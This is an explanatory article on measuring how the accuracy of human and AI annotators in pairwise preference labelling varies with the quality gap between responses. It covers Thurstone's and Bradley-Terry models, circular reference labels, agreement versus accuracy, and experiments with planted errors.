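# Measuring how annotator accuracy varies with the quality gap between two responses

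## Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In pairwise preference labelling, an annotator reads a prompt and two language model responses to it, then picks the better response. The annotator may be a person or another language model. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), human annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses from the model, following written criteria for helpfulness or safety. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how strong their preference is, with options such as "slightly better" and "much better".

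Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single quality score. Training raises the scores of responses that annotators chose relative to the ones they rejected. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leaderboards also use pairwise choices, converting many wins and losses into one score per model, much as chess federations convert game results into ratings. Education researchers rank student essays the same way, under the name "comparative judgment".

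A single accuracy percentage doesn't show how annotators' accuracy varies with the *quality gap*, which is how much better one response in a pair is than the other, on a stated scale. A pair with a gap close to zero is a *near tie*. *Accuracy* is the share of an annotator's judgments that match the *reference label*, which is the answer to "which response is better?" used to score the annotator. An *accuracy curve* plots accuracy against the quality gap.

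*Agreement* is the share of judgments on which two annotators, or one annotator on two occasions, choose the same response. It needs no reference label, which makes it easy to collect and to mistake for accuracy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on stored personal information, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their own pairs again. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first answered "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had answered "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could produce one that large in so small a sample. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the participants were reporting their own preferences and there was no outside answer to match.

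Annotators' accuracy can differ a good deal from how often they agree with each other. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two annotators who are each 88% accurate then agree 79% of the time, and two who are each 73% accurate agree 61% of the time. If annotators share habits, their agreement no longer indicates their accuracy. Two people who always pick the longer response agree on every pair, and both are wrong whenever the shorter one is better.

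### Two pools with the same average

In this invented example, two pools of annotators label the same 200 pairs, of which 100 are near ties and 100 have a wide quality gap.

| | Near ties: correct out of 100 | Wide gaps: correct out of 100 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 54 | 96 | 75% |
| Pool B | 75 | 75 | 75% |

Annotators in pool A read carefully but can hardly see small differences in quality. Annotators in pool B see every difference when they read the responses, but on half of their judgments they click without reading, and half of those clicks are correct by chance. Pool B's *lapse rate*, the share of judgments its annotators make without regard to the pair, is 50%.

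Anyone who saw only the last column would treat the pools alike, which would be a mistake once the mix of comparisons changed. If near ties made up 80% of the next batch, which could happen when both responses come from the same well-trained model, pool A's accuracy would drop to 62% even though its annotators were as skilled as before, while pool B's would stay at 75%.

The two pools also need different remedies. Collecting three independent labels per pair and taking the majority would raise pool B's accuracy on near ties from 75% to 84%, but would raise pool A's only from 54% to 56%, at three times the cost. Pool B needs supervision or different people. Pool A needs more time per pair or better instructions, or it should no longer be given near ties.

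Annotator errors on near ties can matter, even though the two responses are almost equally good. An error on a single pair is often harmless, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of how preference data feeds into training, points out that the later training step can magnify small errors in the learned reward. When that step pushes hard towards high reward, even a small difference between two responses can greatly change which one the model produces.

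### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

The idea that accuracy depends on the gap is much older than language models. Louis Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) starts from the observation that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next, so a handwriting specimen may look a little better today than it did yesterday. Thurstone called the spread of these impressions the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". When people compare two specimens, they choose whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. They usually choose the better one, but if the two spreads overlap they sometimes choose the worse one, and they can do so with full confidence.

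Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published the same year, put this into an equation:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two specimens' positions on the scale of perceived quality, so the left-hand side is the quality gap. σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations of the two impressions. x₁₂ is the observed share of judgments in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.674.

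Thurstone wrote that the share of correct judgments "will of course increase if the two stimuli are chosen farther ...". It also increases when the dispersions shrink. If two specimens each have a dispersion of 1 and their fluctuations are uncorrelated, observers choose correctly 75% of the time at a gap of 0.95. If both dispersions double, as might happen with handwriting in an unfamiliar script, the same gap yields only 63%. Two pairs of responses with equal gaps can therefore differ in difficulty, and an accuracy curve averages over such pairs. Thurstone also thought that practice probably reduces the dispersions. If so, a curve measured on new annotators will not describe the same people after a month of practice.

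Thurstone extended the law from one observer to a group, provided the group is not "split in some curious way", with some members biased towards a particular feature of the specimen and others against it. Preference annotators who disagree about whether long answers are good may well be split in this way.

Thurstone's contemporaries already plotted curves of this kind. The psychometric curve in *The Phi Gamma Hypothesis*, another of Thurstone's papers, plots the share of judgments that a varying stimulus is greater than a fixed standard against the size of that stimulus. The accuracy curve instead plots the share of correct judgments against the quality gap.

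Work on language models mostly uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r makes the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If that difference is the quality gap, and the reference label names the response with the higher score, then

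P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the better response wins, measured in logits. Accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which gives 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at 1 logit and 88% at 2. The first logit adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third only 7, so a small change in the gap affects accuracy most when the gap is near zero. Thurstone's normal curve assumes a different shape for the noise in people's impressions than this logistic curve does, but with suitable scaling the two never differ by more than about a percentage point.

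Van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, applied the Bradley-Terry scale to school essays and art portfolios. They noted that when two pieces are 2 logits apart, the lower-ranked one still has a 12% chance of winning. They also questioned whether a wrong choice should count as an error when the gap is zero, since the judge is in effect guessing.

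### Why the curve has to be measured

The Bradley-Terry curve is an assumption about annotators, which Lambert's book calls a useful approximation. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) call the right model of annotators "essentially an empirical question". They show that a wrong assumption in the reward model about how annotators choose can lead to a badly tuned language model.

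Testing the assumption requires a measure of the quality gap that doesn't come from the choices being tested. In the three samples that van Daal and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of decisions went against the final ranking, but both the ranking and the distances between the pieces came from those same decisions. Someone who fits Bradley-Terry scores to a set of choices and then plots the choices against the fitted gaps will tend to get the Bradley-Terry curve back.

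Annotator accuracy is likely to depart from the formula. The formula implies that accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows, but inattentive annotators may level off well short of that. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two forms of weak commitment. An annotator may label some pairs at random, which caps accuracy however wide the gap, or may be noisier on every pair, which makes accuracy rise more slowly as the gap grows. The formula also assumes that one score per response is enough, but no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, notes that human preferences can take this form: people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison.

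The most awkward departure from Bradley-Terry is accuracy below 50%, because under that model the better response always wins more often than it loses, however small the gap. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an apparent case in *JudgmentBench*. They instructed a language model to write legal documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and practising lawyers chose between them. The higher-level document won 66.9% of all comparisons, but it was also nearly always longer. The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons in which a newly written lower-level document was longer than the excellent one.

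| Human accuracy on the same 300 comparisons | Excellent document longer | Lower-level document longer |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels apart (excellent and intermediate) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| One level apart (excellent and good) | 64.2% | 45.0% |

In the first column, accuracy rises with the gap, as Thurstone would have predicted. In the second, accuracy does not rise with the gap, and both figures are below 50%. With only 12 lawyers, the true values could be nearer 50%, but the fall between columns is large, at 32 points for documents two levels apart (95% confidence interval 15 to 47). It is harder to say how much of that fall is error. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer document may contain more useful analysis. If so, rewriting the weaker document also made the quality gap smaller than the labels "excellent" and "intermediate" imply.

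The same data show how an average can mislead about annotators. In the original comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level document about 74% of the time, while those with twenty years or more chose it about 56% of the time. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, given less credit for length, or had a different idea of what makes a legal document good, but we can't tell which from these two percentages.

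Researchers have three main ways to measure the curve. Two of them use *constructed pairs*, in which the experimenter creates the quality difference on purpose. For a *planted error*, the experimenter copies a response and adds a known mistake to the copy. The texts are otherwise the same, so there is little doubt about which is better. However, someone still has to decide how much worse the mistake makes the response, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those models make themselves.

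A *quality ladder* is a set of versions of a response at ordered quality levels, called rungs. The three levels of legal documents form a short ladder. The experimenter controls the order of the rungs and can widen the quality gap by pairing rungs that are further apart, but the size of each step is unknown. Other properties, such as length, can also increase with quality. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the original legal comparisons.

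The remaining design uses *natural pairs*, whose responses come from ordinary preference collection. Researchers sort the pairs into strata by how much the two responses differ in length or style, then have annotators judge them again. This keeps the responses realistic while controlling for surface differences. But the researchers didn't deliberately make one response better, so they need another way to determine the reference label and the size of the quality gap.

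## Deciding which response is better, and by how much

Few sources provide both a reliable reference label and a good measure of the quality gap. An answer key shows which of two solutions to a maths problem is correct, but not how much better the correct one is.

| Source | Reference label | Quality gap | Main error it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | The version made to be better | Severity of the planted error, or number of rungs apart | The change may lower quality less than intended |
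| Objective correctness | The response with the right answer | None | Right and wrong responses may also differ in format |
| Expert adjudication | The expert's choice | The expert's rating, if requested | Experts make mistakes and have tastes |
| Annotator consensus | The majority's choice | Size of the majority, or distance on a fitted scale | Shared habits, and circularity |
| Stated preference strength | The stated direction | "Slightly better", "much better" and so on | People use the words differently |
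| Reward-model or AI-judge margin | The higher-scoring response | Difference between the scores | The model's own biases |
| Response time | None | Faster choices suggest wider gaps | Reading speed, text length and the interface |

### Labels from outside the judgments

Experimenters who construct a pair, for instance by planting an error in one response, decide in advance which response should be better, but they know for certain only how they changed the text. For example, Yang and colleagues' longer, lower-level legal documents may have been better than intended.

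An answer key is harder to dispute, but judges can pick the right response for the wrong reason. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe this flaw in RewardBench, a test of reward models. In its maths pairs, the preferred response puts the final answer in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model that merely favours boxes would score well. An answer key also can't rank two responses that are both right or both wrong.

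Experts can judge content that ordinary annotators can't check. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science pairs and work experience in software engineering to judge coding pairs. But an expert's choice is still one person's judgment, and the most senior lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study picked the intended document least often. Education researchers can sometimes avoid new adjudication by having examiners compare scripts that already have marks.

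Labelling pairs with AI judges is cheap, but the labels reflect the judges' preferences. RewardBench used GPT-4 to decide some of its labels, and Wang and colleagues point out that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

A reward model's margin has a similar weakness, because it will count length as quality if the people who supplied its training data favoured long responses. The way a margin is calculated can also make it depend on length. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. This score is a sum over all the words or word fragments in the response, so Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct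 Preference Optimization*, tested a version that divides each sum by the response's length.

Errors in the reference label can create a rising curve where there is none. Suppose an annotator is right on 90% of pairs, whatever the gap, and researchers take their labels from the majority of three other people. On near ties those three are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 78% of the time, and the annotator matches it on only 73% of pairs. On wide gaps the three are each right 95% of the time, their majority is almost always right, and the annotator matches it on 89%. A flat curve at 90% now seems to climb from 73% to 89%. (The calculation assumes that everyone errs independently.)

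### Circular labels and circular scales

The problem is worse when annotators' own votes count toward the label they are scored against. If three people choose by coin toss and each is scored against the majority, each matches it 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both others chose the opposite response. Leaving the annotator's own vote out of the label lowers this to 50%.

Fitted gap scales have the same problem. If annotators toss a coin for each pair among three responses of identical quality, there are eight equally likely results. In six of them, one response wins twice, one wins once and one never wins, so if researchers rank the responses by wins, every toss matches the ranking. In the other two, each response wins once, so the gaps are zero and each toss can count only as a guess. Measured accuracy is therefore 50% at a gap of zero and 100% at any wider gap, which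 looks excellent even though the annotators saw no difference between the responses.

Real studies collect more judgments per item, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, van Daal and colleagues counted a decision as accurate if it matched the final ranking, which they treated as the judges' consensus on quality. Two of their three samples were sets of essays by Flemish secondary students, judged by the same 49 people, most of whom worked in education. For the third, 13 art and art history teachers compared 147 visual pieces from Dutch students' art portfolios for originality.

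| | Essays on having children | Essays on organ donation | Art portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions analysed | 1,127 | 870 | 2,193 |
| Mean gap, in logits | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| Accuracy against the final ranking | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy implied by the spread of fitted scores | about 79% | about 79% | about 76% |

The last row needs no individual decisions. It follows from the Bradley-Terry formula if the fitted scores have a normal distribution with the spread that van Daal and colleagues reported. The observed accuracies come out within about three points of it, because of how the usual fitting method works. The method chooses scores so that, for every item i,

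Σⱼ nᵢⱼ · P(i beats j) = wᵢ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times i met j, and wᵢ is the number of comparisons i won. In other words, it moves each item up or down until the formula predicts as many wins as the item had. High accuracy and widely spread scores are then largely the same fact, stated twice. The shape of the curve isn't wholly fixed in advance, since the method matches totals rather than accuracy at each gap.

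A scale estimated from few comparisons per item also fits chance results too closely. In *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma found that estimating the spread of a scale well takes many comparisons, and recommended 41 per item. Van Daal and colleagues had roughly 18 and 13 per essay, and 30 per art piece.

Choosing pairs adaptively can also inflate reliability, the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between items. Some systems save effort by pairing items whose provisional scores are close, so early results influence later pairings. In simulations for *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, this practice could give random judgments a reliability above 0.8. Van Daal and colleagues paired items at random, so adaptive pairing didn't inflate their reliabilities of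 0.74 to 0.86.

The remedy is to fit the scale to one set of judgments and score a different set. Gijsen, van Daal and colleagues (2021) came close to this design in *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing*. They took essays on having children, already placed on a scale, and gave them to a new group of secondary-school teachers. The teachers matched the earlier scale in 120 of about 190 decisions, or 63%. That is far below 82%, but the new pairs were also much closer in quality, with a mean gap of 0.73 logits. The formula predicts about 67% at that gap, and with so few decisions, chance could explain the shortfall. The result therefore doesn't show that the earlier scale was inflated. It also doesn't test the curve at wide gaps, because no pair was more than 1.39 logits apart.

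Van Daal and colleagues were mainly interested in how hard the comparisons felt. Judges rated the difficulty of each one from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). When judges chose in line with the ranking, each extra standard deviation in the gap lowered their difficulty ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations in the essay samples and 0.24 in the art sample. When they chose against the ranking, a wider gap did not clearly lower the ratings. At an average gap, judges rated these decisions 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations harder than decisions that matched the ranking.

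Judges may partly sense when they are making a mistake. It's also possible that some of the fitted gaps were wrong. If a ranking puts two similar essays far apart, judges will find the choice hard and will often go against the ranking. Difficulty ratings would make a poor gap scale in any case, since distance, accuracy and their interaction explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in the ratings. Gijsen and colleagues measured pupil dilation instead and found a similar pattern, but the same factors explained less than 0.1% of the variation in dilation.

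### What stated strength can measure

Asking annotators how much better one response is may be the most direct way to measure the quality gap. For each of the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3, three to five people judged one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Wang and colleagues coded these judgments from −3 to +3, with no zero.

Annotators may have used the words differently. Overall scores peaked near −2 and +2 on the general, science and coding pairs, which one vendor's annotators judged, but near zero on the multilingual pairs, which went to a different vendor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer answers. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would mean the responses really were closer in quality.

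Khorasani and colleagues audited the HelpSteer3 labels to see whether the strength of preference annotators state predicts what another person will choose. They withheld one annotator's judgment of a pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. They then averaged the remaining annotators' stated strengths and checked whether the withheld annotator had chosen the same response, so the results measure human agreement rather than accuracy.

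| Mean strength stated by the remaining annotators | Withheld judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't mean universal agreement, because they exclude cases where the remaining annotators disagreed.

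A deeper reason for those figures is how Wang and colleagues prepared the data. They kept the three judgments of each pair that were closest in strength, and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Opposite judgments of "slightly better" (−1 and +1) can therefore both remain, but a −1 and a +2 cannot, because they are three points apart. So if either remaining annotator said "better" or "much better", the withheld judgment must favor the same response.

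The audit's totals fit this explanation exactly. NVIDIA publishes up to three individual judgments per pair. A unanimous pair supplies three withheld judgments, while a pair that splits two to one supplies only one, because withholding anyone but the dissenter leaves two people who disagree. With 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones, the total is 7,165 judgments from 2,467 pairs, as in the audit. All 118 dissents must fall in the weakest group, so agreement was bound to rise with strength if anyone dissented. Someone would have to repeat the audit on the unfiltered judgments to learn whether stated strength predicts agreement.

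Khorasani and colleagues also compared the judgments with the published overall label, which Wang and colleagues had computed from those same judgments by averaging the three scores and rounding the result. Agreement was 100% at every strength, but Khorasani and colleagues didn't count it as evidence. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to a tie, and the comparison left out ties. Every remaining label therefore comes from three people who chose the same response.

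Unfiltered judgments would still leave the size of the gap mixed up with the noise in people's impressions. Khorasani and colleagues allow for that noise by dividing the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by q, the amount of noise for the prompt:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / q))

A gap of 2 with noise q = 1 gives 88%, and so does a gap of 4 with q = 2. Doubling both the gap and the noise has no observable effect on the choices. An annotator who writes "much better" may have seen a big difference, or a modest one very clearly. A wrong date in a short answer, for example, is easy to spot but may matter little, while a serious flaw in a long legal argument may matter a great deal and still leave readers unsure.

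Researchers can predict accuracy from the ratio of the quality gap to the noise alone, but they need the gap itself to work out how much harm a wrong label does.

### Comparing signals of strength

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared three signals of preference strength on the MultiPref dataset: response time, stated strength ("slight" or "clear") and agreement among the four people who judged each pair. For each signal, they ranked comparisons from strongest to weakest and trained a reward model to give the stronger ones larger score differences. They then tested the models on RewardBench 2.

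Agreement raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did not help, even though people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues compared each annotator only with themselves, and on texts of similar length, to allow for slow readers and long responses. They suspect that MultiPref's additional questions, which asked for reasons and separate ratings, obscured any signal in the response times.

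The comparison favoured agreement over stated strength, because agreement pools four people's judgements, while stated strength was one person's choice between two words. The test was also indirect. A signal that improves a reward model must contain some information about strength, but its steps needn't correspond to equal steps in quality.

### From agreement to accuracy

When they have no outside label, researchers can try to work back from agreement. The earlier formula for two equally accurate, independent annotators adds the chance that both are right to the chance that both are wrong:

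A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

When agreement A is 68%, 2A − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and accuracy p is 80%. An accuracy of 20% would produce the same agreement, so researchers have to assume that annotators do better than chance.

The formula for converting agreement into accuracy is unreliable for near ties, where it would be most useful for estimating an accuracy curve. Agreement of 50% implies an accuracy of 50%, but agreement of 52% implies 60%. With 400 near ties, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2.5 points, so annotators who are guessing could produce an estimate of 60% accuracy.

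The formula also overstates accuracy when easy and hard pairs are mixed. Two annotators from pool A in the earlier example, who are right on 54% of near ties and 96% of wide gaps, would agree on 71% of all pairs. For that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 83%, but the true average is 75%. Researchers can reduce this error by applying the formula separately to groups of pairs with similar gaps.

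Shared bias distorts the estimate more. Suppose two annotators simply pick the longer response on the same 30% of pairs, and judge the rest independently with 80% accuracy. Suppose also that the longer response is better in half of all pairs.

| | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 87% | 87% | 87% |
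| True accuracy | 86% | 56% | 71% |

The formula happens to be nearly right when the longer response is better, but it is off by 31 points when the shorter one is better, even though the annotators agree just as often. Adding annotators with the same habit would only make the wrong answer seem more certain. AI judges can have the same problem, since two judges built on the same model may well share its biases. Detecting the error requires a reference label from another source.

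### Pairs with no right answer

Accuracy is meaningful only if one response really is better. Suppose ten people compare two chatbot answers to a question about abortion, one neutral and one that takes a side, and they split five to five. They may hold firm and opposite views about how a chatbot should handle such questions, or they may all have picked at random. Asking them again a few weeks later can distinguish these cases, because people with firm views will mostly repeat their choices, while people who picked at random will repeat theirs about half the time.

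Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this idea with a classification from survey research. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but has to answer. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. They distinguish both from genuine preferences and from faults in the task, such as careless reading. They propose giving annotators the same item twice, rewording it, and changing the order of presentation, because genuine preferences should mostly stay the same across all three.

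They tried this on two existing datasets in which people gave scores out of 100 rather than choosing between two responses. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had scored the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

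Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 PRISM cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show what kinds of inconsistency occur but not how common they are. Sorting them also took judgment, based partly on content. The researchers reasoned that people have grounds for a strong view about a political question but not about a greeting.

Repeating items also won't identify annotators who are consistent but interpret the question differently. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", so both will pass every repeat test and still disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical checks on whether groups of annotators respond differently to the same items. A study of response pairs could also ask a narrower question, such as which response contains fewer factual errors. If the disagreement disappears, the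 annotators had probably been applying different standards. If it remains and each annotator is still consistent, researchers can check the facts and count the errors.

For pairs where a difference in values remains, a study can report each group's choices separately and leave those pairs out of the accuracy curve, because a majority label would count the smaller group as wrong. The HelpSteer3 filter removes too many pairs. Wang and colleagues took large disagreements as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important, and they removed the pairs in either case. Accuracy measured on the remaining pairs therefore leaves out many of the pairs on which annotators make mistakes, along with the ones that have no right answer.

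Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

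## Planting errors of graded severity

Experimenters can make the quality gap narrower or wider by planting mistakes of different severity in copies of a sound response.

Suppose a sound answer says that adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and that people with liver disease should ask a doctor first. Adding the wrong year for the drug's launch would be a minor error, and writing "40 grams" would be a major one. Deleting the warning would also be serious, but it would add no false statement for an annotator to catch.

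### Building the pairs

Experimenters first need a sound response in which to plant errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied whether AI judges notice errors in the notes of medical consultations. They checked 98 notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An annotator who rejected one of these unaltered notes could well have been right, so the researchers repaired the notes before planting errors.

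In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri (2026) used records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital system. She kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules.

The next step is to list the types of error and grade their severity. Ghafouri's rules have four grades, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death. A tenfold overdose gets the top grade, and a tenfold underdose gets the grade below it. Without written rules, graders may agree very little. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the same details without a rubric, Cohen's kappa was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric it was 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and more items.

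Planting a single error makes it clear what an annotator missed. Planting several widens the quality gap but also gives the annotator more chances to notice an error. If annotators notice each error 30% of the time, independently, they notice at least one of three errors 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Accuracy would then rise with the number of errors even if annotators ignored how much worse the response had become.

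The next step is to check that the planted error is present and that it matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, used an AI judge to check that each error was of the intended type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted grammatically into the response. It supplemented the AI judge with automatic checks and a review by clinicians.

Omissions are especially hard to plant, because a good text often states the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their repaired notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed verification. In most of the failures, the fact was still there in some form, or the note no longer read naturally.

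Discarding failed attempts to plant errors can change the mix of error types. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, one filtering step removed nearly all the implementation errors. We can learn little about annotators' accuracy on implementation errors from an average over the errors that remain.

The experimenter also has to keep annotators from using length or order to identify the better response. Changing a number doesn't affect a response's length, but deleting a warning shortens it, so the experimenter may need to trim the sound version or add neutral words to the flawed one. Each pair should appear in both orders. A judge who always picks the first response will then be right half the time overall, but never in both orders of the same pair.

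Some pairs should contain no error. Ghafouri showed AI judges one run at a time and asked them to flag unsafe ones. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. They also flagged many faulty runs, so they would have looked skilled if the test had left out the correct ones. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a trailing zero to a number, to check that judges weren't simply reacting to any change.

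A few pairs with an obvious answer help measure the lapse rate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed human annotators an ordinary response next to one written for a different prompt. The annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. If careless ratings are correct no more than half the time, the lapse rate was at most about 6%.

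Finally, the experimenter collects choices and decides how to handle ties. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two similar answers to each of 100 factual questions. They inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer by hand and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. Three non-expert human annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose an answer, they chose the one without the planted errors 76.8% of the time.

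About 63% of all judgments favored the sounder answer, 19% favored the flawed one and 18% favored neither. Human accuracy on these pairs is 77% if we leave out ties, 72% if each tie counts as half right, and 63% if ties count as failures. A study that forces a choice will produce a different figure from one that allows ties, even with the same annotators.

### Noticing an error and preferring the sound response

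An annotator who picks the flawed response may have missed the error, or may have seen it and liked the response anyway. Suppose annotators notice the error in a share n of judgments, and then choose the sound response in a share w of those. If nothing else separates the two responses, those who miss the error choose at random:

accuracy = n · w + (1 − n) / 2

An accuracy of 77% could mean that annotators notice 54% of errors and always act on them, or that they notice 90% and choose the sound response 80% of the time when they do. Annotators need more time or a search engine in the first case, and instructions on how much weight to give errors in the second.

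To tell whether raters missed an error or saw it and cared little, experimenters have to ask about errors directly, but the question prompts people to look for them. Hosking and colleagues therefore had one group of crowd workers mark errors in model responses and a different group rate the overall quality of the same responses. The errors were natural, not planted. Responses marked as factually wrong lost some quality points, but far fewer than responses marked as refusals to answer. The quality raters may have cared little about the factual errors, or may not have seen them, since other people did the marking.

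Asking AI judges to explain their choices makes it easier to find cases where a judge noticed an error but disregarded it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which AI judges had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that a value the agent had reported contradicted the patient's record.

AI judges also sometimes choose the right response without identifying the planted error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 700 cases in which judges had correctly chosen the response without the error, and had another AI model check whether the judges' explanations identified it. The checker rejected 78 explanations, and a human reviewer agreed with 68 of those rejections, roughly one in ten of the correct choices. In those cases, the judge gave some other reason or only a vague one.

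### An early study with people and AI judges

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. It wrote six versions of each answer, each at about 100 words and again at about 50, for 12 answers per question. The first version was factually correct, the second had one minor factual error, the third had about three minor errors and the fourth had about three major ones. The other two were factually correct, but one had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English and the other had the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. GPT-4 sometimes left out errors it was told to include, so the researchers read every answer and edited where necessary.

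Each version was compared with the other 11 in both orders, for a total of 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers, all in the United States, made an average of 14 judgments each, or about one per comparison. They could declare a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before answering. Another 20 people judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They qualified by having a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, not by knowing the topics, though Wu and Aji call them experts. Two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also served as judges.

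Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The table gives the ratings of the four versions that are about 100 words long and have no deliberate language mistakes. The figure in brackets is the correct answer's expected score against each flawed one.

| Version, about 100 words | Crowd workers | Human experts | GPT-4 (AI) | Claude-1 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
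| One minor error | 1074 (52%) | 1137 (54%) | 1415 (60%) | 1265 (58%) |
| Several minor errors | 1032 (58%) | 1024 (69%) | 1206 (83%) | 1182 (69%) |
| Several major errors | 1025 (59%) | 892 (83%) | 861 (97%) | 979 (88%) |

The expected scores come from the Elo formula:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two answers' Elo ratings. The formula is equivalent to Bradley-Terry in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one logit. For crowd workers, the correct answer is 66 points (0.38 logits) above the answer with several major errors, which gives it a predicted win rate of 59%. For experts, it is 270 points (1.55 logits) above, which gives 83%.

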